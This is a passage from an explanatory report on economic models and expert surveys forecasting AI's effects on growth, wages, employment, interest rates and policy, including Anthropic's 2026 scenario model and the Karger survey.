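The scenario model that Anthropic published in September 2026 uses nearly the same formula, but also tracks what happens to workers. Its builders, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, divide American workers into two groups. People in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) make up about 62 percent of employment. In the model, AI doesn't directly affect the work of everyone else, from electricians to cooks.

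A user of the model has to supply six main inputs:

- *Tasks affected* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or do. The model starts at 14 percent in mid-2026.
- *Diffusion* is how much of that work people really use AI for, which starts at 10 percent.
- *Gain per task* is how much more productive AI makes the work it touches.
- *Automation share* is the part of AI's work that it does outright, as opposed to helping a person do it.
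- *New tasks* are jobs for people that AI creates, such as checking its output.
- *Job-switching frictions* are the obstacles that displaced workers face in moving to another occupation, and the time employers there take to advertise new positions.

The scenarios differ in all six. The table gives the first five and the main results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
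| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
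| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The productivity part of the model multiplies the labour share by the share of tasks affected, the extent of diffusion and the gain per task. The model expresses the gain as a natural logarithm, so a 35 percent improvement counts as 0.30. In the modest scenario the product is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.7 percent. AI does 4 percent of the economy's work in this scenario, compared with 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's forecast. The gains are also similar, but they arrive several years earlier in the modest scenario.

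In the extreme scenario the same product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or about 14 percent, which is twenty times as much. The share of tasks affected is 2.5 times as high, diffusion is 3 times as high and the gain is about 2.7 times as high, and multiplying these increases gives the factor of twenty. People who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore end up with very different forecasts.

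The gain per task is especially uncertain. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest a starting value of 0.30 to 0.45, while an estimate based on conversations with Claude gives 1.6, or work done about five times as fast. The conversations may overstate the gain because people chose which tasks to bring to AI, and the time they later spent checking the answers isn't included. The extreme scenario assumes that half of that larger gain is real by 2030.

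GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital by 2030 than it would have had without AI, much of it computers that do what office workers used to do.

### Who gains in the scenarios

AI lowers the labour share even when it saves little money. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and a computer can do it for $95. Clients save only $5, but the lawyer loses $100 and the computer's owners receive $95. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so" because they displace workers while saving little money. If the computer's review cost $10, clients would have $90 more to spend on other things, and some of that would become wages for other people.

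In the extreme scenario the savings are large, but workers as a group still gain almost nothing, because they receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger, instead of 60 percent of the smaller one. Income from capital is 81 percent higher. Among workers, people in cognitive jobs bear the losses, while electricians and nurses' aides earn far more because their work has become relatively scarce.

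Whether the average wage rises depends on how easily the economy can build more computers and other capital. When AI takes over a task, demand for capital goes up. If suppliers can meet that demand without raising prices, the whole productivity gain goes to workers as higher pay. If computers stay scarce, their owners can charge more and may take more than the whole gain, which would lower the average wage.

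Anthropic tested this by rerunning the extreme scenario. In the standard version, a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent, and the average wage ends up 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If supply increases by only 1 percent, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If capital is available in any amount at an unchanged price, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher. AI is equally capable and widespread in all three cases. The standard value is half of one published estimate, and the economists chose it as a compromise. It's therefore hard to put much trust in the model's forecast that average wages will rise by 2030, although GDP rises in every version.

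Unemployment depends just as heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. The standard model assumes that pay in cognitive jobs moves halfway to its new level each year. In the extreme scenario, this leaves 17.9 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. If pay adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but wages in cognitive jobs would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, 24 percent would be unemployed, and wages would be slightly higher than without AI. The same assumptions about AI can therefore lead to a forecast of mass unemployment or of sharply lower wages.

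The model also needs a figure for how hard it is to change occupation. In ordinary times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move from one of the two groups to the other. The extreme scenario assumes that searching in the other group is about a quarter as effective as usual, because millions of former office workers would be competing for jobs that employers had not yet created. This is plausible, but no past episode is similar enough to provide a measurement.

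### What the scenarios leave out

The model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also has no recessions, financial crises, catastrophes or changes in government policy. Laid-off workers in the model don't cause further layoffs by spending less, though they would in an ordinary recession. All workers in a group earn the same wage, so a former accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as any other electrician. Most people who change careers start at lower pay, so the model probably understates how much displaced workers lose.

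Korinek and his colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, reports that some of the economists who reviewed it saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible. Users can also enter other assumptions, and Korinek and his colleagues entered the answers to a survey of American adults.

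More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The gain is small because research gets a fixed share of GDP in the model, so when GDP is about 32 percent higher, the research budget is too. That increase would take decades to have its full effect, and even then the stock of ideas would be only about 10 percent larger.

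More importantly, research in the model doesn't improve AI. The user sets AI's capabilities for each year in advance, and no discovery can change them. If AI systems help build better AI systems, the user has to guess the effect and include it in the gain per task. Korinek and his colleagues say that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is therefore probably too low.

### When machines can replace workers

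Another group of models asks what would happen if machines could do all the work, including physical work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the change with two short formulas. Today, output is

*Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is technology. If machines can do whatever people do, output becomes

*Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

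where *M* stands for computers and robots that work in place of people. Firms can't manufacture more workers, but they can manufacture more machines, and this changes how the economy grows.

In a textbook economy where capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by a factor of 2<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.32. A second doubling again raises output by 32 percent but costs twice as much as the first. A bakery runs into the same problem if it keeps buying ovens without hiring bakers. Investment alone can't keep such an economy growing, which is why economists think long-run growth in income per person comes from better technology.

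If firms can also build the equivalent of bakers, doubling all the machines doubles output. Output is then proportional to capital, and the economy grows at a rate of

*sa* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *a* is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Growth never slows down, because each new machine is as useful as the last, and this requires no new inventions.

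The price of the machines is then very important. Imagine a robot that does $50,000 worth of work a year, in an economy that invests 30 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines to wear. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity the robots are the only capital.)

| Price of the robot | Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.25 | 2.5% |
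| $100,000 | $0.50 | 10% |
| $50,000 | $1.00 | 25% |

With the most expensive robot, the economy would hardly grow faster than the United States does today, even though machines could do every job. Complete automation makes fast growth possible only if the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce, and forecasts of 30 percent annual growth assume both complete automation and cheap machines.

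Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews many models of this type. It concludes that, across a wide range of assumptions, fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically and reduce the labour share. It reaches no general conclusion about wages. If the labour share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, the total paid to workers halves if output grows tenfold, but rises to two and a half times its previous level if output grows fiftyfold. The outcome depends partly on natural resources, since an automated economy may run short of land or minerals that factories can't produce.

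Work that people must still do themselves could also limit growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that an economy can automate more tasks every year and still grow at an ordinary pace. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the remaining human work slows overall growth. Physical work is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck as long as robots are poor at it. Personal contact may be another. In *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) expects the "human touch" to become a bottleneck even if machines can do everything else.

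### When research speeds itself up

Growth at a steady 25 percent would be astonishing, but it would still be steady. For growth to keep accelerating, technology itself must improve faster and faster. Economists often describe technological progress with the formula

growth rate of technology = *v* · *R* / *A*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *R* is the amount of research, *v* is a constant and *A* is the level of technology already reached. The number *b* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as people use up the easy ones. An estimate for the American economy puts *b* at about 3.1. Once technology has doubled, keeping up the same rate of progress takes 2<sup>3.1</sup>, or more than eight times, as much research. Countries have sustained their growth partly by training more and more scientists, and that can't continue at the same pace forever.

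AI could change this by making *R* depend on *A*. Better software means more or faster AI researchers, which then produce still better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that such loops are not new, since engineers already design chips on computers that contain earlier chips. But people have done much of the work at each stage. If AI systems take over most research tasks, each improvement speeds up nearly the whole process.

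Whether this leads to an explosion depends on which grows faster, the research workforce or the difficulty of the research. Suppose AI researchers need twelve months to double the quality of their own software, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do. The table shows how long each doubling takes under different assumptions. (The figures are again invented.)

| Assumption | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
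|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Each doubling takes 3 times as much research as the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| 3 times as much research, but the number of computers also doubles each time | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times never add up to more than 48 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinite progress within four years, which is a mathematical singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until it ran into something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of energy. In the middle row, the AI researchers improve themselves just as in the top row, but progress slows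 because the problems get harder too quickly.

The bottom row shows why the rest of the economy matters. The problems are as hard as in the middle row, but better software also helps engineers design chips and brings in money to buy them. Research can then accelerate even though software improvements alone would not be enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general model with several fields of research. Progress in each field can make the others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, a singularity arrives within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other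 fields.

Anthropic's model and the model by Davidson and his colleagues produce hugely different results, mainly because they differ on whether research can improve the AI that does the research. Anthropic's model excludes this feedback and forecasts 0.6 percent more ideas by 2030, while the Davidson model makes it the central mechanism. Korinek is an author of both models, so the difference doesn't come from a disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

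The six-year figure is a weak basis for planning. It starts from the moment AI has fully automated software research, and the model doesn't forecast when that will happen. It also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find once machines do most of the searching, which nobody has been able to observe. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), economists still have to measure the returns to research in such unusual conditions and estimate whether the feedback loops are strong enough for growth to keep accelerating on its own.

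Shortages could also stop the process. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and a lack of computing power or training data could slow software progress no matter how many researchers there are. Davidson and his colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This result is useful, but applying it requires a forecast of how fast automation will spread.

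These models show that an intelligence explosion and an economic explosion are separate events. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that abundant intelligence would boost the wider economy only if people used it throughout the economy. Software might become a thousand times better in a few years while construction companies keep building houses at about the same speed. According to Trammell and Korinek, automating research without automating production might not be enough to transform growth.

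### What a model can forecast

Forecasters can use a model to check whether their beliefs are consistent. If they think AI will do 4 percent of the economy's work in 2030 and make that work about a third more productive, they can't also expect it to raise GDP by 30 percent. A forecaster who expects machines to do all work cheaply soon, but also expects 2 percent growth, has to name something that will hold the economy back. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) attributes the wide range of published forecasts to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation.

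Knowing when to trust a model about the direction of a change is harder. Some reviewers doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI would shrink at all, even though cognitive employment falls in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. Whether those jobs shrink depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices, which the model represents with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

Suppose AI helps lawyers review contracts in 10 percent less time, and the price falls by 10 percent. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients order about 5 percent more reviews, and lawyers work about 5 percent fewer hours. If it is 1.5, clients order about 15 percent more reviews, and lawyers work longer hours. Radiology has looked more like the second case so far. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one.

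A higher elasticity wouldn't protect lawyers from AI that reviews contracts by itself. With an elasticity of 1.5 and the modest scenario's other inputs, the approximate version of Anthropic's formula predicts growth in cognitive employment only if AI automates less than about 23 percent of the work it touches. The modest scenario assumes 50 percent, roughly the automated share of use on Claude's chat service today. The forecast of a decline is therefore reasonable, but it depends on a pattern of use that could change.

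The models are least informative about the pace of AI progress, because users usually have to supply it themselves. But they can show which indicators to watch. All three of Anthropic's scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Nearly all of the difference in GDP appears after 2027, but differences in AI use appear sooner. The formulas behind the scenarios put AI's share of the work in mid-2027 at about 1.9 percent in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one.

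Good surveys could detect a gap that large, but the starting point is only a rough estimate. The figure for the tasks that AI affects comes from how people use Claude, which is only one of several popular assistants. The figure for diffusion is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and his colleagues lowered that 18 percent to 10 percent because a firm that uses AI still does most of its work without it.

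## What do economists and forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

A model can turn assumptions about AI into a forecast, but someone has to judge which assumptions are realistic. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Financial markets also provide evidence of these judgements, because investors who expect AI to transform the economy have reasons to save and borrow differently from those who don't.

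### The survey and its three scenarios

The final sample consisted of 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues mostly treat the company staff and policy researchers as one group of "AI experts". Answering took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

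Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It reviews research literature as well as a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
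- In the *rapid* scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

Participants then estimated how likely each scenario was to match reality most closely. On average, economists gave 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate and 14 percent to rapid. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. AI already seems roughly as capable at programming as the slow scenario describes for 2030, though robots are further behind.

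### Growth, work and wealth

The table gives the median economist's forecasts. "Overall" means all things considered, and "rapid" assumes the rapid scenario comes true. The growth rates are five-year averages.

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
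| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than most official and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared the figure for the late 2020s with nine other forecasts, and eight of them were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. If growth rose by another percentage point to 3.5 percent, as in the rapid scenario, the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast.

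Even so, the median economist does not expect the rapid scenario to bring transformative AI, if that means TFP growth of at least three times its historical average, since TFP growth of 2.5 percent would be about two and a half times the recent rate. The other groups expect somewhat faster GDP growth in that scenario by 2050 than economists do, with medians of 4.0 percent for superforecasters, 4.5 percent for the public and 5.3 percent for AI experts. No group's median is close to explosive growth of 30 percent a year.

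The forecasts for work are more dramatic. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55 percent of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050. The annual rate has not been below 60 percent since the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. To estimate AI's part in the fall, Karger and colleagues compared this forecast with the one for the slow scenario, 59.2 percent. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million of today's 270 million American adults, which they round down to 10 million. They warn that AI might not be responsible for the whole difference, because a world with rapid AI progress would differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

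Economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid scenario, in both 2030 and 2050. They seem to think many people who lose their jobs will retire or stop looking for work, and so will no longer count as unemployed. Anyone who watches only the unemployment rate could therefore miss most of the change.

The income forecasts suggest that typical households would get a small part of the gains. In the rapid scenario, the economy more than doubles between 2025 and 2050, but median household income in 2050 is only 24 percent higher than in 2023. The richest tenth of households last held 80 percent of American wealth in 1939.

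In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expect manual trades and factory work to shrink from 13 percent of the labour force to 8 percent by 2050, while office and analytical jobs stay at about 20 percent. Anthropic's scenarios show the opposite, with office workers losing ground to electricians and cooks. This is probably mainly because Anthropic's model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, while the survey's rapid scenario has robots in every kind of factory. The economists also don't seem to have relied on exposure scores, since Karger and colleagues found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and the share of economists who expected it to grow.

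All these medians come with a lot of uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80 percent range for 2050 is 1 to 7 percent for annual growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for labour force participation. At the low end of the participation range, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

### Why better AI doesn't mean much faster growth

Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their growth forecasts are close to recent growth rates. In their written explanations, they most often argued that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, much as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains, and shortages of power and chips to limit how much AI anyone could run. The fifth of respondents with the highest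 growth forecasts wrote more about scientific breakthroughs. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

The median economist in the survey expected 8 percent of working hours to involve generative AI in 2030 under slow progress and 24 percent under rapid progress. Even 24 percent is low for a world in which AI can surpass people at most tasks, and this low expected use explains much of the modest growth forecast.

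Economists' median forecasts have output per hour growing by 3.2 percent a year under rapid AI progress and 2.0 percent under slow progress. After five years, output per hour would be about 6 percent higher in the rapid scenario. If the whole gain came from the additional 16 percent of hours that involve AI in that scenario, those hours would be about 37 percent more productive. Anthropic's modest scenario assumes a gain of 35 percent, and its extreme one assumes 123 percent. The economists' answers seem to combine very advanced AI with productivity gains typical of much weaker systems. This is a rough check, since the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that some respondents did not fully work out what the rapid scenario implies.

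### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Forecasts published elsewhere differ far more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14. The lowest is Acemoglu's, in which AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. At the high end, growth is about 18 percent a year in a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 percent in a model from Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, the Epoch paper's lead author, says he does not personally predict 30 percent growth in the next ten years.

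Tom Cunningham, an economist, concluded from such comparisons that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, Acemoglu and Korinek would make similar forecasts if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Their assumptions differ enough to make this plausible. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume machines will be able to do all tasks within twenty years.

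But it isn't always clear which assumptions are about AI. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent reflects both what AI could do and how often using it would be profitable, which depends on wages and prices. Several of the other low forecasts draw on his work, so their agreement with him is weak evidence that he is right. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe uses his figures for exposure, adoption and labour savings, and a study for the European Central Bank uses his framework.

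Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's view with a calculation called a variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and measures how spread out a set of forecasts is. For growth in 2030, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers.
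2. From these two curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the same person must expect if progress is slow or moderate.
3. They pooled everyone's curves into one wide distribution, which covers all the growth rates that economists consider possible.
4. They divided the variance of this distribution into four parts, according to whether it came from one person's uncertainty or from differences between people, and whether it concerned AI progress or its effects.

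| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the economy will grow in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will come true | 4.9% | 0.3% |

About 95 percent of the variance is in the top row, so knowing which scenario will come true would remove little of the uncertainty about growth. Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Of the variance that comes from differences between people, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much as disagreement about AI progress. The pattern is similar for participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects makes up 40 percent of the variance and disagreement about progress 0.2 percent.

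This is good evidence against Cunningham's view as a description of these economists, but the 0.3 percent doesn't mean they agree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than about a 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Their wide disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because most of them think rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. If two economists agree that it would add one point, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent, their overall forecasts differ by just 0.2 points. If they agreed that it would add 16 points, the same disagreement would put their forecasts 3.2 points apart.

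An invented example in the paper's appendix shows how the result can reverse. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2 to 2.4 percent. In this example, disagreement about AI progress makes up 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about effects only 3 percent. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who think very capable AI would transform the economy, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists in general.

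The two groups also disagree about economics. When economists imagined AI that surpasses people at most tasks, they expected growth of 3.3 percent, far below what Korinek and Suh's model gives for machines that can do everything. Some of this difference may come from how people imagined the scenario, but it is too large to come only from disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

### Reasons to doubt the survey

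Karger and colleagues point out that each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. Two people who both considered the rapid scenario may have imagined AI with different abilities, and the calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. The written answers suggest that people who departed from the scenario text usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think this affected the result only slightly.

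The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave low and high forecasts only for the rapid one. It therefore counts any disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little for growth, since the median economist's forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points.

A more serious problem is that participants saw charts of past growth and employment as they answered. People's estimates often stay too close to a number they have just seen, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Karger and colleagues accept that anchoring may have kept the forecasts near historical levels. Asking some participants without showing them the charts would have shown how much the charts affected the forecasts.

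The sample may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and had published less in leading journals. Only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. The researchers gave more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, and the results changed little. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a stronger interest in AI among those who responded.

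A second group of economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, as part of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median economist in this group gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was again 2.5 percent, and the forecast under rapid progress was 3.0 percent, slightly lower than in the main survey. The second group thought rapid progress was more likely but did not forecast faster growth. This supports the conclusion of Karger and colleagues, though it would also be consistent with anchoring.

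### When experts expect AI to match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the same panel's forecasts of AI progress itself. Panel members estimated when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The strict definition requires a commercially available system to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person.

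The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. Reports of such surveys often leave out the first number. With it included, the experts' chance is roughly 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20 percent by 2039.

These dates seem late for systems that can already do a day's programming, but one occupation that is hard for AI would be enough to delay the milestone. The dates also help interpret the main survey. In February, the median expert on this panel gave a 20 percent chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match by 2030, even though that scenario sounds about as demanding as this definition. Participants may have been willing to call progress "rapid" if it came closer to that description than to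 the moderate one, even without fully meeting it. If so, their growth forecasts were for weaker AI than the scenario describes.

Forecasts of nearer milestones have been too cautious. In April and May 2026, the experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a person. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This one result is a reason to be less confident in the dates for general intelligence, though it doesn't show that they are too late.

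Panel members also ranked AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity, as a technology of the century, and another 35 percent to the two levels above, which include agriculture and the rise of human beings. In February, however, the panel's median expert had given only a 10 percent chance that American growth would exceed 6 percent in the late 2040s. Both forecasts could be right if AI changes life in ways that GDP doesn't measure well, or if its largest effects on growth are over by then. The forecasts may also differ because people think more freely about a scale of historic inventions than about a chart of GDP.

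On the panel, 68 percent of experts, 67 percent of the public, and 51 percent of superforecasters expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Most experts nevertheless expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive. The relationship forecasts would be hard to check because there is no agreed measure of how good people are at forming relationships.

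### What interest rates would reveal

Investors have more to lose from a wrong forecast than survey participants do. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to infer whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge higher rates. Rates would also rise if people feared that AI would kill everyone, because they would have less reason to save for the future.

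A standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = *d* + *c* × *g* + *x*

where *d* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *x* is the yearly risk of extinction. The number *c* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *c* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Suppose that *d* is 1 percent, *c* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. (All figures in this example are invented.) With growth of 1.5 percent a year, the real rate is 2.5 percent. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 10 percent in ten years, the rate would be 2.5 percent for ten years and 11 percent after that. A 30-year bond would then have to pay the average, about 8.2 percent a year.

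Long-term real rates were far below that level in 2023. Chow and colleagues argued that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Anyone sure of the second explanation could try to profit by betting that rates would rise.

The test is much less informative about modest probabilities. In the example, a promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth about 47 cents today if growth stays ordinary and 9 cents if it takes off. If investors think there is a 20 percent chance of a takeoff, they will pay 0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 9, or a little under 40 cents, which implies a rate of 3.1 percent. Even if the promise were worth nothing after a takeoff, because everyone was either unimaginably rich or dead, the rate would be only about 3.2 percent. That is 0.7 points above the rate with ordinary growth, and many other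 things, including government borrowing, can move long-term rates that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI, but they don't rule out that investors saw a chance like the economists' 14 percent.

Economists have also questioned whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, extra money would matter less to them. But if it led to an expensive treatment that slowed ageing, people might save more to afford it, which would push rates down.

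Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models with opposite results for interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. A later model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20. An office worker who expects the economy to boom but fears losing their job has good reason to save, so rapid growth could increase demand for safe assets.

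Newer evidence from bond markets is just as hard to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. According to *Risk.net*'s *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, long-term yields typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around releases in 2023 and 2024, and began falling before the release dates.

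Under the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction, which would be an odd reaction to impressive new models. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an article by three finance researchers, calls the pattern a puzzle and doubts that lower growth expectations fully explain it. Maresca's later model, in which AI lowers safe rates, could account for the fall. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion, because 30 releases is a small sample and economists disagree about which way rates should move.

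### Official plans and possible policies

Governments base their budgets on forecasts that assume less change than economists expect. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares projections for the US Congress, expects about 62 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. The median economist's overall forecast is 58.3 percent. If the economists are right, there will be roughly ten million fewer workers than the office expects, and so fewer people paying taxes on wages.

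Karger and colleagues also asked about six possible policies. Economists most favoured paying for retraining, with 72 percent supporting up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation. They expected this to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point under rapid progress, or about 2.8 million people. That is less than half the difference in participation they expect between rapid and slow progress.

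Economists expected a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one to raise participation more than any of the other policies, but only 14 percent of them supported it, compared with 57 percent of the public. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by two points and leave growth unchanged, and 37 percent of them supported it, compared with 48 percent of the public. The public's forecasts for growth and participation differed only slightly from the economists' forecasts, so the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what governments should do.

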